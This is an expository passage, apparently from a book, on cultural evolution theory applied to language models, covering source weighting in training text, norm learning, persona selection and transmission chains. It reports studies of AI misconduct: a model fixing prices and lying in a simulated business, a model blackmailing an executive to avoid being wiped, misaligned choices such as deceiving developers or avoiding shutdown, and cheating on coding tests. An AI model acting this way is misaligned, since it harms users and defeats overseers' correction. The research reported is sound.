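In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) let prestige develop during an online quiz. They recruited 269 people and put them in groups of up to ten. The quiz had 100 two-choice questions on subjects such as art history and which of two things weighs more. On any question, participants could copy another member's answer instead of giving their own, and they scored a point if the copied answer was right.

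For the first 40 questions, participants in some groups could see one another's scores before choosing whom to copy, while those in other groups saw only random ID numbers. Before copying anyone on the remaining 60, participants chose which of two facts about the others to see. One was always how many times the group had copied each person during the first 40 questions, which was the measure of prestige. The other was either the ID number or the score.

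Participants preferred the measure of prestige only when the earlier copying had followed scores and those scores were now hidden. They did not prefer it when the earlier copying had followed ID numbers, which made it uninformative, or when they could see the scores directly. Henrich and Gil-White's theory predicts this, since prestige is a substitute for information about success.

Other experiments support the theory less clearly. Brand and colleagues describe a study in which Canadian children copied the preferences of an adult whom bystanders had watched more often than those of an adult the bystanders had ignored. A second, larger study found that children were no more likely to copy a prestigious adult's pointless actions than anyone else's. In a third, adults designing an artefact on a computer could see how long others had supposedly spent viewing each participant. They relied on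 these viewing times as often as on actual scores, although the experimenters had made the times up. The scores appeared only in the last set of trials, so the participants may have got used to relying on viewing times. People seem to use prestige in some tasks, but not always sensibly.

### When some sources count for more

A simple rule describes what happens when learners weigh their sources. Each source gets a weight, and a variant's share in the next generation is its holders' share of the total:

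pᵢ′ = Wᵢ / W

Wᵢ is the combined weight of the sources that hold variant i, and W is the combined weight of all sources. Suppose there are ten sources, two with weight 4 and eight with weight 1, so W is 16. If only the two heavy sources hold a variant, Wᵢ is 8, and the variant rises from 20 per cent to 50 per cent in one generation. Under full conformity, it would have fallen to about 10 per cent. Prestige can therefore spread a minority variant that conformity would suppress.

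For a single variant, the same rule can be written as a change in its share p:

p′ = p + Cov(w, x) / w̄

Here w is a source's weight, w̄ is the average weight, and x is 1 for sources that hold the variant and 0 for the others. In the example, dividing the covariance of 0.48 by the average weight of 1.6 gives the rise of 30 points. The formula is the selection term of the Price equation. Weights matter only where the heavily weighted sources differ from the rest. Giving Wikipedia ten times its normal weight would not change how a model spells "cassava", because nearly everyone spells it the same way.

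The pretraining loss, as the cassava example showed, treats all writers alike. But a document that appears four times in the training text pushes them four times, which amounts to giving its writer a weight of 4. Leaving a document out gives its writer a weight of 0. If engineers repeated the two heavy sources four times each, the average loss at a point where they disagree with the other eight would be:

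L(p) = −0.5 ln p − 0.5 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.5, the share that the source-weighted rule gives. A network matches the proportions separately for each kind of writer it can distinguish, so the weights mostly affect its answers when nothing in the prompt indicates a source, which is how most people ask their questions.

### Engineers choose the sources

For GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected the web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Readers give upvotes voluntarily, so this rule comes close to prestige bias in Henrich and Gil-White's sense, although an upvote may express anger or amusement as easily as respect. Reddit's users were also disproportionately young and male. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from 2016 in which 71 per cent of them were men and 59 per cent were aged 18 to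 29. The paper also reports that, in an open copy of the GPT-2 collection, 1 per cent of the web domains supplied 75 per cent of the documents, with British and American news sites at the top of the list.

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program called a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from a random sample of the web. OpenAI then filtered web pages to favour those that resembled the first group. It also trained the network on Wikipedia several times over. The classifier uses only a page's words, with no information about its writer or what readers thought of it. Jiménez and Mesoudi distinguish cues in how others treat a person from cues in the person's own appearance or possessions. Counting upvotes relies on the first kind, while the classifier relies on something closer to the second, like a patient choosing a doctor by the white coat.

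Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt such a filter to find out whose writing it keeps, and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They matched most of the schools with census data on the surrounding area. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher, though each difference was modest. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score rose by about one point for a doubling of local home values, and a school in a wholly urban county scored about seven points higher than one in a wholly rural county. Together, the school and area characteristics explained 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

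Subject matter made a much bigger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered a piece's score by five points. Students who wrote about food in the first person were therefore at a disadvantage wherever they lived.

The filter also failed to favour accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. Participants in Brand and colleagues' quiz did not favour a prestige cue unrelated to success, but a filter applies its cue either way. However, engineers use such filters mainly to remove repeated boilerplate, pornography and hate speech. Gururangan and colleagues also did not train a model on the filtered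 text, so their study shows which writers the filter favours but not how far this skews a model's values.

Developers still use classifiers to select training text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues used DCLM-Baseline, which they called the best-performing open collection of training text. Its makers ran a classifier over a larger web collection and kept the documents it rated as high quality. Other teams, including the developers of Meta's Llama 3, have used a language model to score documents for qualities such as being "educational", so one model helps decide whose writing the next one copies. About 42 per cent of the text in DCLM-Baseline comes from 0.2 per cent of its web domains, though this is partly because large sites publish more.

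In all these cases someone other than the learner chooses which sources to favour, much as parents choose their child's school. This hardly matters for predicting the model's values, because the source-weighted rule uses only the weights, not the reasons for them. Where the writers its developers favoured disagree with everyone else, a model's unprompted answers should lean towards the favoured writers' views.

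### Whether a network learns whom to trust

A network is trained to predict every document it receives, reliable or not, but it might still rely more on some documents than others when it answers questions. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained the model on two kinds of text. One was questions and answers about the people, such as what "xyz" did for a living (she was a queen). The other was statements of who an alias stood for, such as "xyz" being Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the second never did.

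In a second stage, the model trained on statements about new aliases, with no questions, and the statements were correct under both tags. When the experimenters then asked about the new people, the model answered better if the statement had carried the previously reliable tag. The training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of statement, so the model had learned to reproduce them about equally well. But the statements with the previously reliable tag had more effect on its answers to other questions.

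One possible explanation is that the first stage moves the parameters to a point where learning a reliable-looking statement also shifts the related answers in the same direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the gradients and found this alignment, but they are not sure what causes it. They also varied how often the tags were right. When the "reliable" tag was right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a statement fitted the questions and answers it had seen. People make a similar mistake when they believe an expert who is wrong.

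The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. It also weakened as the number of examples in each training step grew. On one test, which asked directly who an alias was, statements with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag, and the experimenters could not explain why. Nobody knows whether the effect matters in ordinary pretraining, where sources rarely have such clear labels.

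Any such bias would be closer to success bias than to prestige bias, because the tag gained its influence from a record of accuracy, and respect for the source played no part. An experimenter could test for prestige bias by training a model on two equally accurate sources, one of which other documents quote with admiration, and checking whether the model makes more use of that one.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that labeling useful text can also help a model store the facts in it. They trained models on invented biographies mixed with junk. With seven tokens of junk for every useful one, a model could store only one-twentieth as many useful facts as it could without the junk. When they put the same special token in front of every useful passage, without any explanation of what it meant, the model could store half as many as without the junk. The useful passages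 were about people who came up repeatedly, so the token marked text as worth remembering rather than as true.

Gao and colleagues tried source labels on real web text. They put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the last 10 per cent, so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 240 billion. The labels could also steer the model. It answered 60.9 per cent of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

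This looks like respect for good sources, but another of their tests suggests otherwise. When they replaced each domain with a random string, the model did just as well on the standard tests. The benefit therefore came from knowing which documents belonged together, and a site's good name added nothing. The lower score with the 4chan address needs no distrust either, since a model that imitates each source separately will write like 4chan when the prompt says 4chan. (Each figure comes from a single training run.)

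Later work also suggests that the network isn't learning to defer to good text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that labelling documents with their web address sped up training, but labelling them with a quality score made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a quality score does help if it is fine-grained enough, and that combining it with the address brings no further gain. If the network were learning to defer to good text, even a rough score should have helped somewhat. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels made models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage.

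### Who is speaking

Finished models do respond to who is speaking in a prompt. Bito et al. noticed that conformity depended on who a model's colleagues were, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports a systematic test of this. The experimenters gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, including logic puzzles, science questions and a written version of Asch's line test. Each model also saw seven other participants agree on a wrong answer. The experimenters varied only how the prompt described the model and those participants.

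| Who gave the wrong answer | How often the models adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no description | 13.3% |
| Members of the model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Models of the same family | 16.4% |
| GPT models, from another family | 6.9% |
| Participants labelled "safety-aligned" | 19.6% |
| Participants labelled as not safety-aligned | 6.2% |

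The differences from the first row for humans and for models of the same family were not statistically significant. People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity to an obviously wrong answer was 32 per cent without group labels, 58 per cent when the answer came from the participant's own group and 8 per cent when it came from another group.

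The colour groups cannot involve prestige. The prompt assigned the model to Group Blue without giving a reason, so belonging to Group Green is no evidence of skill or standing. The models more likely picked up the habit of siding with their own group from human writing. In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. But when the language models had such an ally from the other group, their conformity to their own group rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent on average across the three kinds of group.

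The safety label is the closest thing to a prestige cue in the study, because it implies that someone has vouched for the participants. It affected answers to questions on which safety training gives no expertise, such as the length of a line. Henrich and Gil-White similarly expected prestigious people to have influence even outside the field where they earned their prestige. But a model has a decent reason to discount participants described as not safety-aligned, since they might be trying to mislead it. That does not explain why the models followed participants described as safety-aligned more often than those with no description.

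Prompting the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the group effects. Conformity to participants with no description fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, and the average effects of a unanimous group's identity were no longer significant. Developers who use small models without reasoning to save money would still encounter these effects.

Models can also prefer other models' writing when no label identifies the author. Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that language models favour communications written by language models. A model may give higher ratings to wording close to its own. That would be a content bias, since it concerns the text and not its author's reputation. Swapping the authorship labels on the same pair of texts would show how much of the preference depends on the label and how much on the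 wording.

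## Learning rules of conduct

Someone who can recite a cassava recipe knows most of what there is to know about it, but people can know a norm without following it. Most people who cheat on their taxes, for example, could recite the rule they are breaking. A model's training text may teach it every norm its writers held, but we would still need to know whether the model follows them.

### How people come to keep a norm

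A girl at her first funeral might notice that nearly everyone wears black, that her grandmother praises a cousin's plain dress, and that an uncle in a football shirt gets angry looks. Nobody states a rule, but she can work one out from what people do, approve of and punish. Years later, she might wear black to a funeral in a town where nobody knows her.

Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich argued in 2011 that people have evolved a psychology for learning norms, which they defined as "learned behavioral standards shared and enforced by a community". Once groups had such standards, people who broke them suffered for it, so selection favoured those who spotted the standards quickly and wanted to follow them.

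Heyes (2023) reviews accounts of this kind in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* and finds the clearest statement in Sripada and Stich (2006), who propose two inborn mechanisms. The first detects signs that a norm exists and infers what it requires. The second stores the rule and makes the person want to comply and to punish anyone who does not. People then follow the norm for its own sake, even when nobody would catch them breaking it. Sripada and Stich's followers point to diners who tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and to players who give away more money than they have to in anonymous one-off games. Some players even pay to punish a cheat who did them no harm.

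Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult they have watched, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish an unfair division between two other people. But several studies found that young children share less than some apes do, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023). The review concludes that in every society, children's ways of treating others develop through exposure to norms, though the norms vary greatly from place to place.

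Bailey House and colleagues observed this process in 2013 with 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults from six societies, which included foragers, herders and city dwellers. Participants chose whether to give another person a reward. When giving required no sacrifice, children in every society gave more often as they grew older. When giving meant a sacrifice, children in every society gave less often as they approached middle childhood. After that the societies diverged, as children moved towards what the adults around them did. Local norms therefore had more influence when giving required a sacrifice.

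People also keep adjusting their behavior to the group around them. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025) reports that brief exposure to a new group is enough to change how children behave. It also describes a study in which Smith and colleagues followed Hadza foragers as they moved between camps. Camps continued to differ in how much their members contributed to the common good, even though membership changed often.

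Heyes accepts that norms are essential to human cooperation but doubts that people inherit a special mechanism for them. She thinks that, as with imitation, general learning processes explain part of the ability, and that children develop the rest, such as explicit reasoning about what is allowed, by interacting with other people. She also objects to defining norms as rules in the head, because nobody has said what such a rule is when it is not a sentence. She instead defines norms in terms of how people comply with them, enforce them and comment on them. This definition is convenient for language models, because we can observe all three behaviours without first deciding what a rule inside a network would look like.

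### Stating a norm, voicing it and acting on it

People often endorse rules that they do not follow. Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris found in 2013 that children aged three to eight said they should share equally, but did not do so until they were seven or eight.

A language model could *state*, *voice* or *act on* a norm, such as the one against price-fixing. It would state the norm by explaining that rival sellers must not agree on prices and why. It would voice the norm by writing convincing dialogue for a shopkeeper who turns down such a deal. It would act on the norm by turning down the deal when it runs a shop itself and the deal would make more money. Current assistants easily do the first two. But *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit, it fixed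 prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

Pretraining rewards a model for learning what a rule says and how people who follow it talk. Predicting a textbook on competition law requires knowing the rules it describes, and predicting a novel about an honest shopkeeper requires knowing how such a person talks. Pretraining doesn't test whether the model would follow a rule when breaking it would be to the model's advantage, because a model that only predicts text never has anything to gain by breaking a rule.

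Voicing a character and acting as one are less distinct for a model than for a person, however. An agent acts by writing commands, so a model that writes as an honest shopkeeper while connected to a real shop is running it honestly. But it may stop writing as that character when the instructions, the profits or the setting favour a different one. Only tests in which breaking the norm would be advantageous can show whether it does.

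### Whether a predictor resembles what it predicts

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's good conduct is a performance. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a bar. This would not make her drunk. If somebody kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, since a drunk actress might confuse one drunk with another.

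Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the objection that people often predict anger by feeling a little of it. They reply that this works because people share the same kind of brain, so each can use their own as a template for someone else's. A network at the start of training doesn't resemble anyone and has to learn to predict many different minds from scratch. They think becoming angry would be a poor way to do this. Even if a network simulated an angry person internally, they would not expect the anger to spread to the whole network. They conclude that a model trained only on the kind things people have said might move its readers to tears, but that "it wouldn't be real."

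The argument is convincing about base models, which have to continue an abolitionist's pamphlet as readily as a slaveholder's, but less so about norms in an assistant. Drunkenness suits the argument because it would spoil the actress's work, but honesty would not obviously spoil a network's predictions, so training would not remove it for the same reason. The example also concerns what the actress feels, whereas a shop's customers mostly care about what the shopkeeper does, and they would get the right change from an actress who played an honest shopkeeper every day in a real shop with real money.

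The customers have reason to worry because the actress has a life outside the shop. She has rent to pay and might one day empty the till. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that something similar is true of language models, and that "something unknown" and not very human-like is behind the mask. Their argument about prediction does not establish this, because it shows only that the network need not share the character's wants and leaves open whether it has any of its own.

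### A character that brings its norms with it

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, defend a different view, the *persona selection model*. On this view, a network learns in pretraining to write as many characters, or *personas*, because predicting a story requires some representation of what the people in it believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues say that the idea is not original to them and that they are unsure how complete an account it gives.

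On this view, a model learns norms in groups. When developers train it on an example, the network in effect infers what sort of character would respond that way, and the Assistant becomes more like that character. A few thousand examples of patient, truthful answers would then also teach the model rules that no example mentioned, such as not reading other people's letters, because patient and truthful characters in human writing usually follow them.

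Bundling can also spread bad behavior. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models began expressing a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that somebody who plants security holes unasked is probably malicious, while somebody who does so on request is only following instructions. They compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

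Researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they could adjust to increase or reduce this wider misbehaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Post-training therefore seems to have drawn on a type of character that the model had already learned from human writing in pretraining.

Documents alone can change the Assistant too. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", without any examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. The model had turned a statement about a character into that character's behaviour, at least for a habit with no downside.

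Marks and colleagues describe several views of what lies behind the Assistant character. At one extreme is an alien performer with its own goals, much as Yudkowsky and Soares describe. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. As evidence against the first view, they note that post-trained models given text outside a chat mostly continue it as a base model would. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file.

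Another of their experiments shows that the network does more than predict neutrally. In the prompt, a user promised the model a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one if it came up tails, and the text broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave the two results about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was meant to be the user's. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against the extreme view that a post-trained network only predicts text, though they think many of the other possibilities they consider can explain it.

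A system could break a norm that its character keeps. Suppose developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to write as a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. That character would be honest, but the user would still be deceived. Good norms in a persona are therefore enough only if nothing outside the persona determines which persona answers.

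### Changing the text and measuring the conduct

If the cultural analogy holds, changing the mix of training text while keeping the training procedure the same should move a model's values toward those in the text. Since the start of 2026, several groups have tested this on one subject, how AI systems behave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One received ordinary web text, and another received web text with most documents about AI removed. The other two received the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, in which an AI faced a dilemma. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one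 of which was *misaligned*, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers and users would want, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios matched ones in the synthetic documents, and others came from a textbook that the documents did not draw on.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios matching the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
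| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The base models moved in the predicted direction, except that the documents about bad behaviour had no effect in the other scenarios. Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The good documents often described an AI that considered the wrong action and explained why it rejected it, so they taught the norm in situations where the AI was tempted to break it.

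All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given good examples. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training still produced most of the benefit. The added documents also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

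Contrary to the simple prediction, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned to represent bad conduct clearly is easier to train out of it. If so, a text's effect on values depends on later training, much as a child raised among thieves might learn to steal or learn to recognize and oppose theft.

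The tests were also easy, and each model was trained only once. The model picked between two written options for an AI assistant, which shows how it portrays such a character, and choosing well had no downside.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used harder tests. *Midtraining* is a short stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model continues to predict documents, now from a chosen set. OpenAI trained a model the size of its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the documents Tice and colleagues had written. One version trained on documents about good AI, a second on documents about bad AI, and a third had no midtraining. All three were then trained with reinforcement learning to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training.

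On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the three models ranked as expected, though with smaller gaps. On seven conversational tests, the model trained on text about good AI and the one trained on text about bad AI mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests that required a series of actions, including coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suspects that any document about AI misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent to the model, whether or not the AI in it misbehaves.

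Anthropic had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In its main test, the model does have something to lose by behaving well. The model works in a fictional company and learns from emails that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. An earlier generation of Claude often threatened to expose him. The paper concludes that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

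Anthropic trained base models on documents about Claude's *constitution*, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, mixed with stories about admirable AIs. The models' rate of blackmail in a test fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although few of the documents resembled the test and the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, which may be why the two companies found that the effects persisted to different degrees.

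Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant simply resisted similar temptations lowered misconduct, averaged over three such tests, from 22 to 15 per cent. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set, in which the assistant never faced temptation and only advised users who did, produced the same improvement. Learning the reasons for a norm apparently carried over to new situations better than learning what to do. But the trained models still answered "what do you think?" differently from "what does Claude think?", so they had not fully taken on the character's beliefs as their own.

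Documents can also determine which of two lessons a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how firmly such a lesson holds. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. It can either follow the Qalvori Charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work, or hire the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest, so that the examples fitted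 either motive. In later tests where the Charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the clerk hired the cheapest crew against the Charter. The model's rate of following the Charter fell to 13 per cent. It could still recite the Charter, and it said it preferred rules to profit about as often as before. The model made the Charter's choice less often the more that choice cost, whereas cost had made little difference without the 164 examples. This is the clearest case so far of a model that states and endorses a norm but usually does not act on it.

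The 164 examples may have had so much influence because the other 8,028 did not show which motive to prefer. A new clerk who had read the company handbook, then saw colleagues ignore it whenever following it cost money, might well draw the same conclusion and keep praising the handbook. Hadza who move camp seem to adjust similarly. The Charter is an arbitrary rule that nothing else in the model's training text supports, while millions of documents reflect the assumption that lying needs an excuse. The result therefore shows how little it takes to overturn a norm learned from documents about one invented institution. The norm against lying may well be harder to overturn.

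Other tests by Baines and colleagues found a weakness in learning rules from description. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses, reading about the Charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a model with 27 billion parameters. Both gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. In another model, reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments removed most of the Charter's influence. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew. Most of these results come from a single training run, and companies may have better methods than the published ones.

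### Exposure without punishment

A child at a funeral and a model that reads about funerals both encounter approval and disapproval directed at other people. The three-year-olds who corrected a puppet demonstrate that a child can learn a good deal just by watching. So the child and the model do not differ simply in whether anyone punishes them.

A child who sees an uncle get angry looks for wearing a football shirt has a reason to behave, partly because she does not want such looks herself. Sripada and Stich argue that she also has an inborn wish to comply with any norm she detects, while Heyes gives more weight to a history of rewards and corrections. Pretraining supplies neither the wish nor the history, so a model that reads about the uncle only gets better at predicting the looks.

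People also learn from enforcement which rules count. Most communities profess more norms than they uphold, and a new driver soon finds out how far over the speed limit the police will let people drive. Writers record some of this, since people complain about hypocrisy. But a model that relied on official statements would mistake many unenforced rules for enforced ones, and it cannot test a rule by breaking it to see who objects.

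Post-training is closer to enforcement, because the model acts and then receives a score. But the scores cover only the situations that developers thought to include. Claude's early safety training was like raising a child whose parents corrected her only at the dinner table, so that her conduct elsewhere depended on what she had read. Rewards can also reinforce the wrong motive when two motives earn the same score, as they did for the clerks. Rewarding good conduct directly can have broader effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved OpenAI's models outside the areas of training, and that the gains held up when testers tried to undo them.

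Human enforcement also continues for as long as a person lives among others. Her neighbours react to her conduct and she reacts to theirs, which publicly commits her to the norms she defends. Because a released model's parameters stay fixed, a user's anger at a broken promise may affect only the rest of that conversation.

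## Models trained on text that models wrote

A user's anger at a model's broken promise may not change that model's parameters, but if she posts the conversation online, engineers may include it in the text that trains the next model, which then learns partly from what its predecessor wrote. Repeated over several models, this process could amount to cultural evolution, though a single pretraining run cannot.

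### What a chain of learners converges on

Psychologists study repeated copying with *transmission chains*, experiments in which each participant learns from the previous participant's output, as in the game of telephone. In the mathematical version, called *iterated learning*, a learner sees some data, such as a few sentences, and forms a hypothesis about the language they came from. The learner then produces new sentences, and the next learner learns from those.

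Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner reasons by Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a *prior*, P(h), which is the probability she gives to hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, she revises it to the *posterior*:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

She then samples from the posterior, which means that she adopts one hypothesis at random with these probabilities. Suppose that at some point in the chain, learners hold each hypothesis j with probability P(j), exactly as the prior has it. The probability that the next learner adopts hypothesis i is then:

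Σ_d P(i | d) Σⱼ P(d | j) P(j) = Σ_d P(i | d) P(d) = P(i)

Once the learners' hypotheses are distributed according to the prior, they therefore stay that way. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain also approaches the prior from any starting point, as long as it can move from any hypothesis to any other. The prior influences every learner, while the first learner's data enter the chain only once.

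In their simplest example, two languages agree on whether to call an object "gavagai" for half of all objects. Speakers make a mistake 5 per cent of the time, each learner hears about a single object, and the prior gives the first language a probability of 60 per cent. If the first speaker uses the second language, their formula implies that the first learner has a 36 per cent chance of acquiring the first language, rising to 50 per cent for the second learner and 58 per cent for the fourth. If the first speaker uses the first language instead, the fourth learner's chance is 61 per cent, so by then the starting language hardly matters.

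The outcome is different if learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. In the same example, they would end up speaking the first language about 95 per cent of the time, whether the prior gave it 51 per cent or 94, so a slight preference in each learner becomes nearly universal in the chain. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can count as a way of choosing the most probable hypothesis, so a chain of neural networks need not reproduce the proportions of the prior.

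Experiments with people support the idea that passing information along a chain of learners shifts it toward the learners' biases. Kalish (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, reports that when participants learned a mathematical relation from one another, the chains converged on the participants' own biases. According to Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, these chains reached a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relation they started from. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two studies in which chains of adults learned a small artificial language containing unpredictable variation. The variation gradually disappeared, although each adult had only a weak tendency to remove it.

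*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the theorem to measure a model's prior by running a chain of prompts. It also warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

A language model's prior depends on when the chain starts. Griffiths and Kalish stress that a prior need not be innate, since it includes everything that makes a hypothesis easy to adopt, such as experience in other areas. If engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on its predecessor's output, most of its prior comes from human writing, so the chain should drift back towards habits the model learned from people. If each model started from random parameters and trained only on model-written text, the chain would drift towards whatever such networks learn most easily.

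### Retelling and attraction

Researchers who study culture disagree about whether selection or change during copying has more influence on what people come to believe. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich favour selection, in which a story becomes common because people repeat it more often than its rivals. Dan Sperber's *cultural attraction theory* gives more weight to the changes people make when they retell a story. If most retellers change a story in the same direction, its versions will move towards the same form, called an *attractor*, even if nobody prefers to repeat that form.

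Suppose a story has two versions, one in which a man carries an old woman's bag for her and one in which he steals it. If 30 per cent of people who hear the kind version retell it as a theft, and 10 per cent of those who hear the theft version retell it as a kindness, the theft version will eventually make up 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent, of retellings, whichever version came first. The same formula applies to Griffiths and Kalish's two languages, so their theorem describes a form of attraction in which the learners' prior determines the attractor.

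Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, found a tendency of this kind in a model. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to summarise a text, gave it the summary to summarise, and then repeated the step once more. They ran five such chains for each of five texts or sets of texts from earlier experiments with people. One story mentioned a man who "takes" an old woman's bag without saying why, and the summaries mostly made him a thief. Other results concerned which details survived:

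| Details that survived better | Compared with | Estimated advantage in the share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Those that fit gender stereotypes | Those that contradict them | 6 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Social information, such as an affair | Non-social information, such as the weather | 32 points |
| Warnings of physical danger | Other statements about a product | 52 points |
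| Negative statements without danger | Neutral statements | 7 points |

These are *content biases*, because whether a detail survives depends on its content. People showed the same preferences in the original experiments, with small differences. For example, people at first kept details that contradicted stereotypes better than those that fitted them, while ChatGPT, from the first summary onward, favoured those that fitted.

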